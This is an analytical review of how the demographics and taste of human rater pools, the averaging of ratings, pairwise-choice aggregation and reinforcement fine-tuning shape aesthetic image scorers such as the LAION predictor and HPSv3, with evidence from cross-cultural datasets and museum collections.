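Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025) analysed both datasets in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* and reached a partly different conclusion. They identified education, photography experience and art experience as the key factors, but not age or gender. They also found more subjectivity in judgements of artworks than of photographs.

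The disagreement over education may come from the method. Chen and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which measures how many ratings must move along the scale, and how far, to turn one group's distribution into another's. It reflects any difference between the distributions, including one group's greater use of extreme scores, which an average can hide. It also increases when one group gives higher scores overall, so a large distance doesn't prove that the groups rank images differently. Education in LAPIS ranges from primary school to doctorate, and the groups at either end are probably small, which would make their distributions unreliable.

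A person's traits are much less useful for predicting their ratings than knowing what they have liked before. Maerten and colleagues trained a model to predict individual ratings from the image and the rater's traits. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 0.70 for raters who had also supplied training data, but 0.28 for raters who were new to the model.

### The same paintings in Japan and China

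Higashi reanalysed LAPIS and nine other public datasets to test whether differences in private taste arise because people value the same qualities to different degrees or because some people prefer what others dislike. He found statistical signs of opposing preferences in LAPIS, but not for faces. LAPIS raters differed most over abstract and figurative art. The pool as a whole preferred figurative works, but 28% of raters leaned towards abstract ones.

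The preferences form a single-peaked distribution that extends past the neutral point, so these 28% are not a separate group. They don't belong to an obvious social group either. The taste profile that Higashi's model inferred from a person's ratings predicted their liking for abstract art well, but did not predict their age, sex or interest in art. The lack of a link with interest in art seems to conflict with the gap between novices and experts, but both findings can be true if that gap is small compared with the variation within each group.

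To compare taste across cultures, Higashi used XPASS-Vis, in which 129 people in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the LAPIS artworks. Individual taste varied much less in XPASS-Vis than in LAPIS. Across all the qualities in the model combined, 9.6% of LAPIS raters had preferences that ran against the pool's, compared with 3.1% of XPASS-Vis raters. Higashi warns that culture, recruitment, age and the rating scale could each account for this difference. The raters' ages are also unclear, because he calls them university students while XPASS-Vis gives a range of 20 to 67.

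In his results, a model using only the average taste of the Japanese and Chinese raters predicted individual ratings in that sample with a correlation of 0.473. A model using only the average taste of the LAPIS raters predicted the same people's ratings almost as well, at 0.466. For these paintings, then, replacing one pool with the other would have changed the average ranking very little.

This is good evidence of agreement across cultures, but only about Western art, since the LAPIS styles run from Early Renaissance to Minimalism. It doesn't show whether the two samples would agree about Chinese ink painting or a mixture of traditions. The comparison also treats Japanese and Chinese raters as one group.

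### VOIR DIRE: American and Chinese raters

The sharpest disagreement between cultures comes from VOIR DIRE, a benchmark introduced in *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). It contains 626 AI-generated pictures, half with American subjects and half with mainland Chinese ones, showing food and drink, fashion and people, or architecture and symbols. Each picture is matched with one from the other culture that has the same question and similar lighting and composition. For example, an American celebratory meal is matched with a Chinese one.

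Five American and five Chinese raters, all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, answered the question about each picture on a scale from 1 to 5. They also placed each picture on a scale from −2 (Chinese) to +2 (American). The two groups placed the pictures similarly. The American pictures averaged +1.61 among the American raters and +1.70 among the Chinese raters, and the Chinese pictures averaged −1.51 and −1.68.

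The two pools' average evaluations, however, correlated at −0.12, with a typical gap of 1.77 points on the five-point scale and 2.89 points for Chinese food. But people within each pool agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individuals and is 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese raters. That is far more agreement than in XPASS-Vis, and it reverses the usual pattern, in which individuals differ more than groups.

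Lee and colleagues designed the items to be contestable and discarded pairs on which the cultures were likely to converge, so the −0.12 does not estimate how much Americans and Chinese people agree about images in general. For example, they dropped a cup of instant noodles with the question "How good does this look?" because both pools gave it similar ratings. A random set of pictures would almost certainly have shown more agreement. Even among the items they kept, both pools rated 227 pictures high and 39 low, so they clearly agreed on 42% of the items.

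The overall correlation between American and Chinese ratings was negative because of differences between subgroups of pictures. Within subgroups of similar pictures, the correlations were weak but positive, from 0.04 to 0.39. On average, the American raters scored American pictures 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese raters scored Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher than American ones. Each group preferred its own culture's food, clothes and buildings, but their tastes were otherwise slightly similar.

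The design also has other features that limit what it can show about aesthetics. Some questions ask about appropriateness or desirability rather than beauty. Raters judged a picture's quality on the same screen where they judged whether it was Chinese or American, which may have encouraged them to answer as representatives of a culture. Each pool had five people, and another five could give a different result. The reported confidence interval, −0.20 to −0.04, is about as wide as the number of pictures alone would produce, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty from the choice of raters.

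Lee and colleagues repeated the test with 60 real photographs of subjects already in the benchmark, to check that the generated images were not causing the disagreement. The correlation between the pools was 0.06, the same as for the matching generated images, and the typical gap was 1.53 points instead of 1.72.

They then gave the pictures to six vision-language models of the kind that some developers use as scorers, three from American developers (including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) and three from Chinese developers. The models' average distance from each pool, in points, was:

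| Pictures | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

On Chinese pictures, even the models from American companies were much closer to the Chinese raters. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

Much of this is explained by how rarely the models gave a 1 or a 2. The American raters gave 213 pictures an average of 2 or less, but only 10% to 24% of the models' ratings of those pictures were that low. Since the Chinese raters gave higher ratings than the Americans on most of the contested items, a model that rarely goes below 3 will end up closer to the Chinese raters, whatever it has learned about either culture. On items that the Americans rated higher, the same tendency would bring the models closer to the Americans.

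Lee and colleagues argue that the models also have a real cultural leaning, because telling them to answer as a typical American did not remove the tilt. On Chinese pictures, five of the six models stayed closer to the Chinese raters under every such instruction. But the instructions also did little to correct the shortage of low ratings. The most effective one raised the share of low ratings on those 213 pictures to only 22% to 27%, so the shortage could still explain part of the remaining tilt.

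Showing the models five pictures with human ratings did not help. The models' ratings moved slightly further from those of the American raters on Chinese pictures, and it made little difference whether the example ratings came from Americans or Chinese people. A developer who checked one of these models against only one pool of raters would get a misleading idea of how well it agrees with people in general, so Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each pool separately.

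### When do group differences move an average?

Individuals within a group usually differ more than groups do, which is the main objection to worrying about rater composition. The Viennese students had similar backgrounds but strongly private taste, and Higashi could hardly infer demographic traits from people's preferences. He suggests that researchers may do better to study inferred taste than to divide people by self-reported attributes.

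The objection is sound as a claim about individuals. It does not follow that groups leave averages unchanged, because personal differences tend to cancel out in an average and a common leaning does not. For an image rated by n people, the average is

average = shared taste + Σ (group's share of the pool × group's leaning) + average of n personal deviations

If personal deviations have a standard deviation of σ, the last term has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which shrinks as the pool grows. The middle term depends on the mix of groups, not on the number of people.

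A difference between groups that looks negligible in individual ratings can still shift an image's average score. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.4 points on some kind of image, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in ratings. With 210 votes on each image, as in the AVA photo contest data, personal deviations typically move the average by about 0.14 points, while replacing one group entirely with the other moves it by 0.4.

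Personal deviations cancel only across many people, however many ratings each person gives. Fifty people supplied most of the Simulacra ratings behind the LAION predictor, and 57 made all the choices behind HPS v2. With σ = 2, the average taste of 50 people would still differ from their group's average by about 0.28 points, nearly as much as the group difference in the example. In pools this small, which individuals took part can matter almost as much as which groups they came from.

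A few tenths of a point matter near a high threshold. Raising LAION's minimum score from 6 to 6.5 keeps only about one in nineteen of the images that passed at 6. If half the rater pool changed groups and the full 0.2-point shift passed into the scores, about two-thirds of the disfavoured images above 6.5 would fall below it. This estimate assumes that the number of such images falls at the same rate as the score rises.

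The largest shifts may come from recruiting people by taste, intentionally or not. In LAPIS, 28% of raters leaned towards abstract art. If recruitment had doubled that share to 56%, the pool's average preference for figurative art would have shrunk by about four-fifths, assuming preferences follow a bell curve. Age and gender quotas would probably not have revealed the change. Contest sites, AI-art communities and entry tests like HPSv3's can all select for taste.

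## How does the taste of a rater pool become a model's score?

Developers train scorers on ratings or on choices between pairs of images. Training on ratings averages the tastes of different groups, weighted by how many ratings each group gave. Choices work more like votes, so a slight preference can count as much as a strong one. With either method, a small gap between two images' scores can grow into a large difference in what a generator produces.

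### Ratings become a weighted average

Suppose several people rate the same image and a model has to predict all their ratings with one number. Under squared error, the best number is the mean. If group g gave a share w_g of the ratings, and its own mean rating of image x is m_g(x), the model learns

f(x) = Σ w_g m_g(x)

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for any "hidden context", their term for something that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity.

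Each group's weight is its share of the ratings, not its share of the population. Suppose group A gives a painting an average of 7 and group B gives it 4. If the two groups are equally large, the average opinion in the population is 5.5. But if A supplied 90% of the ratings, the model learns 6.7, which is above LAION's strictest threshold of 6.5.

Chen and colleagues trained models on ratings from some groups in PARA and LAPIS and tested them on ratings from others, such as women's ratings for training and men's for testing. The accuracy of the predicted mean scores varied significantly with the make-up of the groups, so averaging had not removed the training group's taste. Some of that variation may reflect how generously each group scored.

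The weights can also differ between kinds of image, because raters often choose what to rate. A model has too few ratings to treat every image separately, so it generalises across images that its encoder represents similarly. Each group's weight, w_g(x), is therefore its share of the ratings for images similar to x.

This can create a difference in scores where there is no difference in taste. Suppose group A gives portraits and landscapes an average of 7, and group B gives both an average of 5. Neither group prefers one to the other. But if A supplies 80% of the portrait ratings and 20% of the landscape ratings, the model learns:

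- portraits: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6
- landscapes: 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.4

Differences in generosity don't affect the ranking when everyone rates the same images, but here they put portraits 1.2 points ahead.

The LAION predictor is an extreme case because its three rater pools rated separate sets of images. If one pool scored more generously than the others, the predictor learned to give higher scores to the kind of images that pool rated. We can't tell from the ratings alone how much of any score gap between photographs and AI images comes from the images and how much from the raters.

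The same problem exists within the contest data, AVA, where people voted on how well a photograph did in a themed contest. Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014), in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, list the average vote for several themes. It was 5.64 for one contest on skyscapes, but 4.80 for "Fear", 4.79 for "Despair" and 4.95 for "Shadows". A vote therefore has two parts:

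vote = quality of the photograph + effect of the contest

The predictor isn't given the contest a photograph entered, but it can detect that a picture is dark or frightening. It will therefore attribute the contest's effect to the picture's content and give lower scores to gloomy images, including those that voters thought were excellent treatments of a gloomy theme.

Some of the gap may be real, since contests attract different entrants. Two of the five highest-scoring contests were open only to previous award winners. Taylor and colleagues point out that the Simulacra and logo ratings added a different kind of measurement to the same scale, since their raters scored images without a theme.

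### What averaging discards

An average also doesn't show whether people agreed. Marchesotti and colleagues describe a photograph from a contest called "Faceless" that averaged 5.46, close to the middle of the scale. Its votes had a variance of 5.27, or a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The comments indicate that many voters found it funny.

Votes on most AVA photographs roughly follow a bell curve. If the votes on this photograph did too, about a third of the voters gave it a 7 or higher. For a photograph with the same average but a standard deviation of 1.4, which is typical for AVA according to *NIMA* (2017), the share would be less than a quarter. A model trained on averages treats the two photographs as equally good, and a filter set at 6.5 would remove both.

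Marchesotti and colleagues looked through photographs with similar average scores and found that the ones that divided voters tended to be edgy or open to interpretation, while the ones voters agreed on tended to have conventional styles and subjects. Averaging therefore discards the information that distinguishes an unconventional picture with keen supporters from a conventional one that nobody minds.

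This finding comes from looking at examples, not from a controlled test. Some of the disagreement was probably about the contest rules. Contests without a theme had some of the lowest disagreement, which suggests that voters in themed contests disagreed about whether entries fit the theme.

Models may also underrate unconventional images by predicting scores too close to the average. *NIMA* reports that models trained on AVA usually predict scores near the overall average of about 5.5. Under squared error, this is the safest guess when a model has little relevant information. An unusual picture resembles few of the training images, so its predicted score will probably stay near 5.5 even if the people who rated it liked it.

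### Pooled choices can reverse an order

Choosing between pairs avoids the problem of generosity, but the result still depends on the mix of raters. Suppose group A picks image x over image y 70% of the time, and group B does so 10% of the time. If A makes a share a of the choices, the pooled rate for x is

0.7a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.6a

The Bradley-Terry model turns this rate into a gap in scores:

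| A's share of the choices | How often x is picked | Score of x minus score of y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | +0.32 |
| 66.7% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 |

x scores higher when A makes 80% of the choices, but y scores higher when each group makes half. The order flips when A's share falls below two-thirds, even though neither group's tastes change. The threshold is that high because A's preference is weaker than B's. A chooses x at a rate 20 percentage points above an even split, while B's rate is 40 points below.

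With more than two images, the model has to reconcile many such rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks the images by their Borda count. An image's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that a rater picks it over another image. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each image any score.

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts as many wins for each image as the image actually had. It can predict more wins for an image only by giving it a higher score, so the images with the most wins get the highest scores, regardless of who chose them or how strongly they preferred them.

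As a result, a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with a strong one. Imagine five people who would rate a photograph and an ink painting as follows:

| Raters | Photograph | Ink painting |
|---|---|---|
| Four people | 7 | 6 |
| One person | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 6.0 | 6.6 |

A model trained on the ratings scores the painting higher than the photograph. If the same people, with the same opinions, instead pick the image they like better, the photograph wins 80% of the choices, and a model trained on those choices scores it 1.4 points higher than the painting.

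Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example from outside art. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off. These users slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them.

They also show that no method can always recover the average ratings from choices alone, however many choices it has. A Borda count is equivalent to ranking all the images by how much each person likes them, then averaging each image's ranks across people. Someone who loves an image can do no more than rank it first. This limit can be a defect, but it also prevents a few people with extreme views from dominating the score.

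In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues made the options with the highest average value controversial, so that each was worth twice its average half the time and nothing the other half. A model trained on choices closely followed the Borda count instead of the average value. By my calculation from their formula, options with an average value of 0.8 to 1 scored the same as uncontroversial ones worth 0.35 to 0.45. If art that divides people works the same way, a scorer trained on paired comparisons could rate it far below its average appeal.

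A Borda count also depends on which other images are in the comparison. Suppose 60% of raters rank a portrait first, a good ink painting second and a poor ink painting third. The other 40% rank the good painting first, the poor painting second and the portrait third. The portrait beats each painting 60% of the time. The good painting beats the portrait 40% of the time and the poor painting every time, for an average of 70%, so the good painting gets the highest score. The fitted model gives the good painting a 58% chance of beating the portrait, although 60% of raters prefer the portrait.

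The portrait would score higher without the poor painting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda counts, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head to head. For scorers, this means the choice of images can change the ranking even if the raters stay the same.

### When does strength of preference get through?

In the example of the photograph and the ink painting, each person always picked the image they liked better. Real raters are less consistent, and this can help a strong minority. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model:

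P(rater picks x over y) = σ(k × (rater's liking for x − rater's liking for y))

The number k sets how consistent people are. With a high k, even a slight preference decides nearly every choice. With a low k, people with a slight preference pick almost at random, while those with a strong preference still choose fairly reliably. For the same five people, the results are:

| k | Each of the four picks the photograph | The fifth person picks it | Pooled rate |
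|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.1% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 20% | 48% |

At k = 0.2, the painting wins, as it does in the average ratings. This requires the randomness to depend on the strength of the preference. Careless clicking unrelated to the images carries no information about that strength. Developers who keep only the most consistent raters may remove some useful variation along with the carelessness.

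Even with this kind of randomness, choices only partly reflect how strongly people like an image, because the curve σ flattens out. Once someone picks an image 99% of the time, liking it twice as much can hardly change their choices. Gölz and colleagues calculated how far the selected option can fall short of the best one as a result. They put each person's liking on a scale from 0 to 1 and considered raters who each make one comparison. If people pick an option they like at 1 over an option they like at 0 about 73% of the time, average liking for the best option may be 1.08 times that for the selected one. If they do so 99% of the time, it may be 2.5 times as high.

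These are worst cases with many options, but no way of combining the choices can guarantee a better result, and a Borda count can do even worse.

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, choices rank images in the same order as average ratings if people's deviations from the average are independent from image to image and equally spread for every image. Purely personal quirks might come close to meeting this condition. A group-by-image effect breaks it, because someone who likes one ink painting more than average will tend to like the next one more too.

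### How small gaps become large ones

Best-of-n selection magnifies a gap fairly slowly as n grows. In the earlier example of two styles half a standard deviation apart, increasing the batch from 100 images to 1,000 raises the favoured style's share of top images only from about 78% to 84%.

Fine-tuning can have a much larger effect. When the penalty for drifting from the original generator, weighted by β, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the best solution has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

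new probability of x ∝ original probability of x × exp(s(x)/β)

The gap between two scores is therefore divided by β and then put through an exponential. Suppose x and y now stand for two styles that the generator originally produced equally often, with the score gaps from the example of groups A and B. After fine-tuning, the share of x would be:

| β | 80% of choices from A | 50% of choices from A |
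|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2% |

At β = 1, the generator reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1, it produces almost only x with the first pool and almost only y with the second. Actual training usually stops before reaching this solution, and the effect of a given β depends on the scorer's scale, so the table shows the direction and possible size of the effect, not a forecast.

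Without a penalty, the best solution is to produce only the highest-scoring output, however small its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average score itself creates this pressure towards a single output, and that the penalty only counteracts it.

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), can magnify small gaps further. It generates several images for a prompt and adjusts the generator according to each image's advantage:

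advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose two images score 0.301 and two score 0.299. The standard deviation is 0.001, so their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 0.6 and 0. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that scorers often give similar images nearly identical scores, and that training then exploits the scorer's small biases. Optimising for HPS v2 led to over-saturated images, and optimising for another scorer led to unnaturally dark ones. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests filtering out prompts whose images score alike and adjusting the division by the standard deviation.

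Wang and colleagues instead replace scores with the share of comparisons each image wins within its group. This makes training less sensitive to tiny, erratic differences, but it would not remove a small, consistent preference for one style, because that style would still win most of its comparisons.

Optimisation can change who appears in a picture as well as its style. When Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise scores from HPS or ImageReward, a classifier then labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White.

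### Other ways a skew can enter

Raters are only one possible source of such a result. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced social bias through each stage of training a video generator. They found that two preference datasets, HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic, strongly favoured White people. The scorers trained on these datasets amplified this bias, and fine-tuning passed biases on to the videos.

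The raters' preferences could explain this, but so could the images in the datasets. These came largely from generators, which may have depicted White people more often or more skilfully. HPS v2 and PickScore also both build on CLIP, so they could share a leaning that came from CLIP rather than from the raters.

**The image encoder.** A scorer can only reward differences that its encoder represents, and it may inherit associations from the encoder's training. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested this in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* by editing 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 photographs. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore, MPS, HPS v2.1 and HPSv3, at 0.49 to 0.68. It was not among the top five attributes for plain CLIP, which suggests that preference training added this leaning.

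Only CLIP is a true control. They treat the LAION predictor as a second one on the grounds that it doesn't use human preference data, but it does use human ratings. Attractiveness was not among the predictor's five strongest correlations either, so training on human judgements doesn't always produce this pattern.

The same people may choose differently if their instructions change. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank faces by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference". Participants tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher in both cases, but the effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). This might explain why ImageReward, whose raters' instructions stressed fidelity, showed a weaker link with attractiveness, though it also had different raters and a different encoder.

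*Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets* (Offerman, 2023) found a smaller effect from wording. Offerman compared LAION's question, "how much do you like this image", with several alternatives based on research into aesthetics, and most made little difference. The participants' region had no detectable effect on their ratings. Her samples were small and the images showed only buildings, so neither result rules out an effect for faces or art.

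Most of the LAION predictor's training images are photographs, and Taylor and colleagues suggest this may explain why it gives photorealistic pictures high scores. Different raters scoring the same images might not have changed this.

Many scorers judge an image together with its prompt, so an image may score low because the model rates it a poor match for the prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that scorers reflect how common things are in the real world. For example, if a prompt names an occupation but not a gender, a picture showing the more common gender in that occupation could score higher even if raters had no preference between the pictures.

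Researchers often test for bias by editing a photograph and comparing the scores before and after. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports that scorers penalise changes to the original pixels in either direction. A lower score after darkening someone's skin therefore may not show a preference for lighter skin, because lightening it would also lower the score.

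## Which art and which cultures score low?

The LAION predictor gives its highest scores to realistic landscapes, street scenes and portraits, mostly by Western or Japanese artists. When researchers ran it on images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, nothing from the departments for African, ancient American and Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic or Ancient West Asian art reached 6.5, a common threshold for a high-quality image. However, those departments mainly hold objects rather than pictures, and European objects scored about equally low. The predictor clearly favours some kinds of picture, but there is much less evidence that it scores works lower because of their culture.

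### The museum test

Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain images from the museum, whose collection covers about 5,000 years. Only 177 reached 6.5, or about one in 1,400. Of these, 72 were oil paintings, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, 26 were watercolours and 15 were photographs. The table shows 12 of the museum's 19 departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | 6 or more | 6.5 or more |
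|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 | 0 |
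| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 4.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates Western art above art from most of the world. They call this an "imperial gaze", meaning that white, Western taste sets the standard for all art. They also say that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the gap.

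The type of object may explain most of the difference. The African, ancient American and Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic and Ancient West Asian departments have 38,607 images between them, slightly more than European Sculpture and Decorative Arts. None of those images reached 6.5. About 27 would have at the museum's overall rate, but only one at the rate for European Sculpture and Decorative Arts, so a count of zero is unsurprising. At the lower threshold of 6, the non-European departments did slightly better, with 19 images against 12. Greek and Roman art, which Western artists treated as a model for centuries, has the lowest median score of all.

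The scores of individual images fit this explanation. In a random sample that Taylor and colleagues examined from their three datasets, all 27 images that scored 6.5 or more showed landscapes or nature, cities, or people. Half of the 40 images that scored below 5.5 showed inanimate objects.

A cultural skew could still exist within a medium. The Islamic department holds miniature paintings and manuscript pages as well as ceramics and carpets. If Persian miniatures scored well below European paintings of similar subjects, medium couldn't be the reason. Department totals can't show this, but researchers could check it because the museum's records include each work's medium. The departments are also crude cultural categories. Taylor and colleagues point out that a single department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania is a remnant of the colonial idea of "primitive art".

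### Why do Japanese prints score so high?

A third of the museum's top-scoring images are Japanese prints, which a simple preference for Western art can't explain. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the prints fit Western taste because of Western artists' long fascination with "eastern" art, a fascination they consider racist. This is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact, and low scores for the prints would also have counted as evidence of Western bias.

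Two 19th-century artists known for landscapes, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 60 Japanese prints that scored 6.5 or more, so the result does not show that Japanese art in general scores high. Museums often own several copies of a famous print, so there may be fewer than 55 different designs. The Asian Art department had exactly 60 images at 6.5 or more, the same as the number of Japanese prints, so probably none of its Chinese, Korean or Indian works reached that score.

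The prints might score high because they show landscapes, or because they are famous in the West and common on the web. Comparing Chinese landscape scrolls with Japanese prints of actors could help to separate these explanations. The scrolls should score higher than the actor prints if subject matters most, and lower if familiarity does. The apparent absence of Chinese works at 6.5 slightly favours familiarity, but lack of colour might also explain it. Many Chinese landscapes are in black ink, and fewer than 1% of the museum's mostly Western drawings and prints, many of them also without colour, reached 6.

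### Is the predictor a measure of photorealism?

Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. Most are by Western artists working between the mid-1800s and mid-1900s, so they differ mainly in subject and style.

| Genre, style or artist | Images | Median score | 6.5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 | 4.9% |
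| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 | 3.8% |
| Nude paintings | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 | 0% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 | 4.9% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 | 5.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 | 97.2% |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 | 98.8% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 | 0.1% |
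| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 | 0% |

Cortès and Blanchard, who painted Paris street scenes, supplied less than 0.5% of the images but about 16% of those that scored 6.5 or higher. If WikiArt counts all their works as cityscapes, they account for that genre's lead, because 3.9% of the other cityscapes scored that high, about the same share as for landscapes.

The score gap between Cortès and Picasso is larger than the gap between any two museum departments, although both men worked in France. An aesthetic filter set at 6.5 would keep nearly all of Cortès's work and remove nearly all of Picasso's. It would narrow the range of Western art as well as exclude art from elsewhere.

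Taylor and colleagues propose that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". This fits the low scores for abstract art, but several of their own results don't fit:

- European paintings at the museum reached 6.5 about seven times as often as photographs did.
- Woodblock prints, with their outlines and flat areas of colour, look nothing like photographs.
- Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median than realist ones.
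- Dalí painted impossible scenes in a precise, realistic technique, and his median is below Picasso's.

A preference for pleasant, recognisable scenes fits these results better. It also fits the random sample that Taylor and colleagues inspected. Of the 27 images in that sample that scored 6.5 or more, 11 showed landscapes or nature, nine showed cities and seven showed people.

Other evidence on whether scorers favour photorealism is weak. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* presents its finding that scorers penalise altered photographs as independent support for this preference. But preferring an untouched photograph to an altered one is different from preferring photographs to paintings, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about how scorers rank art from different cultures. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a rival scorer, criticises the LAION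 predictor for scoring anime and casual snapshots too high. Only the anime example conflicts with a preference for photorealism, since snapshots are photographs, and the criticism concerns just one anime image and two snapshots. The report attributes the high scores to training data from AI-art communities, but about 60% of the predictor's training images were contest photographs.

A preference for realistic scenes can lower the scores of a culture's art even if the predictor has learned nothing about that culture. According to Taylor and colleagues, Western critics judged art for centuries by how well it imitated reality, and modern artists who broke with this standard often drew on less realistic non-Western art. Traditions that don't aim for realism will tend to score low for the same reason that Cubism does.

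### Do newer scorers like paintings any better?

HPSv3 is newer and was trained on far more comparisons, but it also gives many paintings low scores. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) used it to score about 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS art dataset. The paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of 12 on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while AI-generated images in a polished style can score 10 to 15.

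To check whether the paintings' difficulty was the cause, they used BLIP, an encoder not trained on preferences, to match each painting with its caption. BLIP scored the correct pairs at 0.996 and shuffled pairs at 0.086. The leaderboard is still an imperfect comparison, because HPSv3 judges an image together with its prompt, and the paintings had machine-written captions instead of the leaderboard's prompts.

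Guo and colleagues also tested how scorers rate unconventional images when the prompt asks for them. They generated one ordinary image and one deliberately blurred, gloomy or clashing image, then had scorers rate both against the second image's prompt. Plain CLIP scored the requested image higher 91% of the time, PickScore 85% and HPSv3 38%. A vision-language model supplied the correct answers, but it agreed well with human judges.

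In a similar test with faces, HPSv3 chose the angry face for a prompt about anger 19% of the time, while BLIP chose it 96% of the time. HPSv3 therefore ranks conventional appeal above what the user asked for. These tests concern style and mood, not culture, but they suggest that a scorer built on newer data can favor a narrower range of images than older scorers do.

### What image captions show

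Taylor and colleagues' third dataset was LAION's own collection of about 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5. They searched the captions for words describing people and tested whether each word was more or less common among the roughly 625,000 images with scores of 6.5 or more. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [ P(word appears, given a score of 6.5 or more) / P(word appears) ]

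The PMI is 0 when the word is equally common in both sets, positive when it is more common among the high-scoring images, and negative when it is less common.

For example, "white" and the group of words "Latino", "Latina" and "Latinx" each had a PMI of −0.95. With logarithms to base 2, which are usual for this measure, the ratio is 2^−0.95, or 0.52. Images with these words were about half as likely as average to reach 6.5. (With natural logarithms, the ratio would be 0.39. Taylor and colleagues don't give the base.)

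PMI does not show how many images are involved. Among the high-scoring images, 9,617 had captions containing "white", but only 26 had captions containing one of the Latin American terms. If the ratio is 0.52, a neutral filter would have kept about 50 images with those terms.

Words for women had the highest PMI and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions, more than any other identity term. Words for men and LGBTQ+ people were less common in high-scoring captions than expected. "Gay" appeared in 102 of these captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in nine, "bisexual" in two and "non-binary" in none. Images whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to reach a score of 6.5, and those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims were less likely. Taylor and colleagues give no counts for men or religions, so it is unclear how many images those results involve.

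They interpret the result for women as a "male gaze", in which pictures present women for men to look at. They cite the critic John Berger, who made the nude in European painting a central example. Only three of WikiArt's 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or higher. The predictor may favour portraits of women, but it apparently does not favour nudes, the genre that best fits the theory.

Results for ethnic terms are even harder to interpret. Images whose captions mentioned Asian or African people were more likely to score at least 6.5 than those whose captions mentioned Caucasian or European people. But as Taylor and colleagues point out, people who write captions often leave whiteness unmentioned. The caption for a photograph of a white woman may just say "woman", so the captions that do say "Caucasian" are an unusual group.

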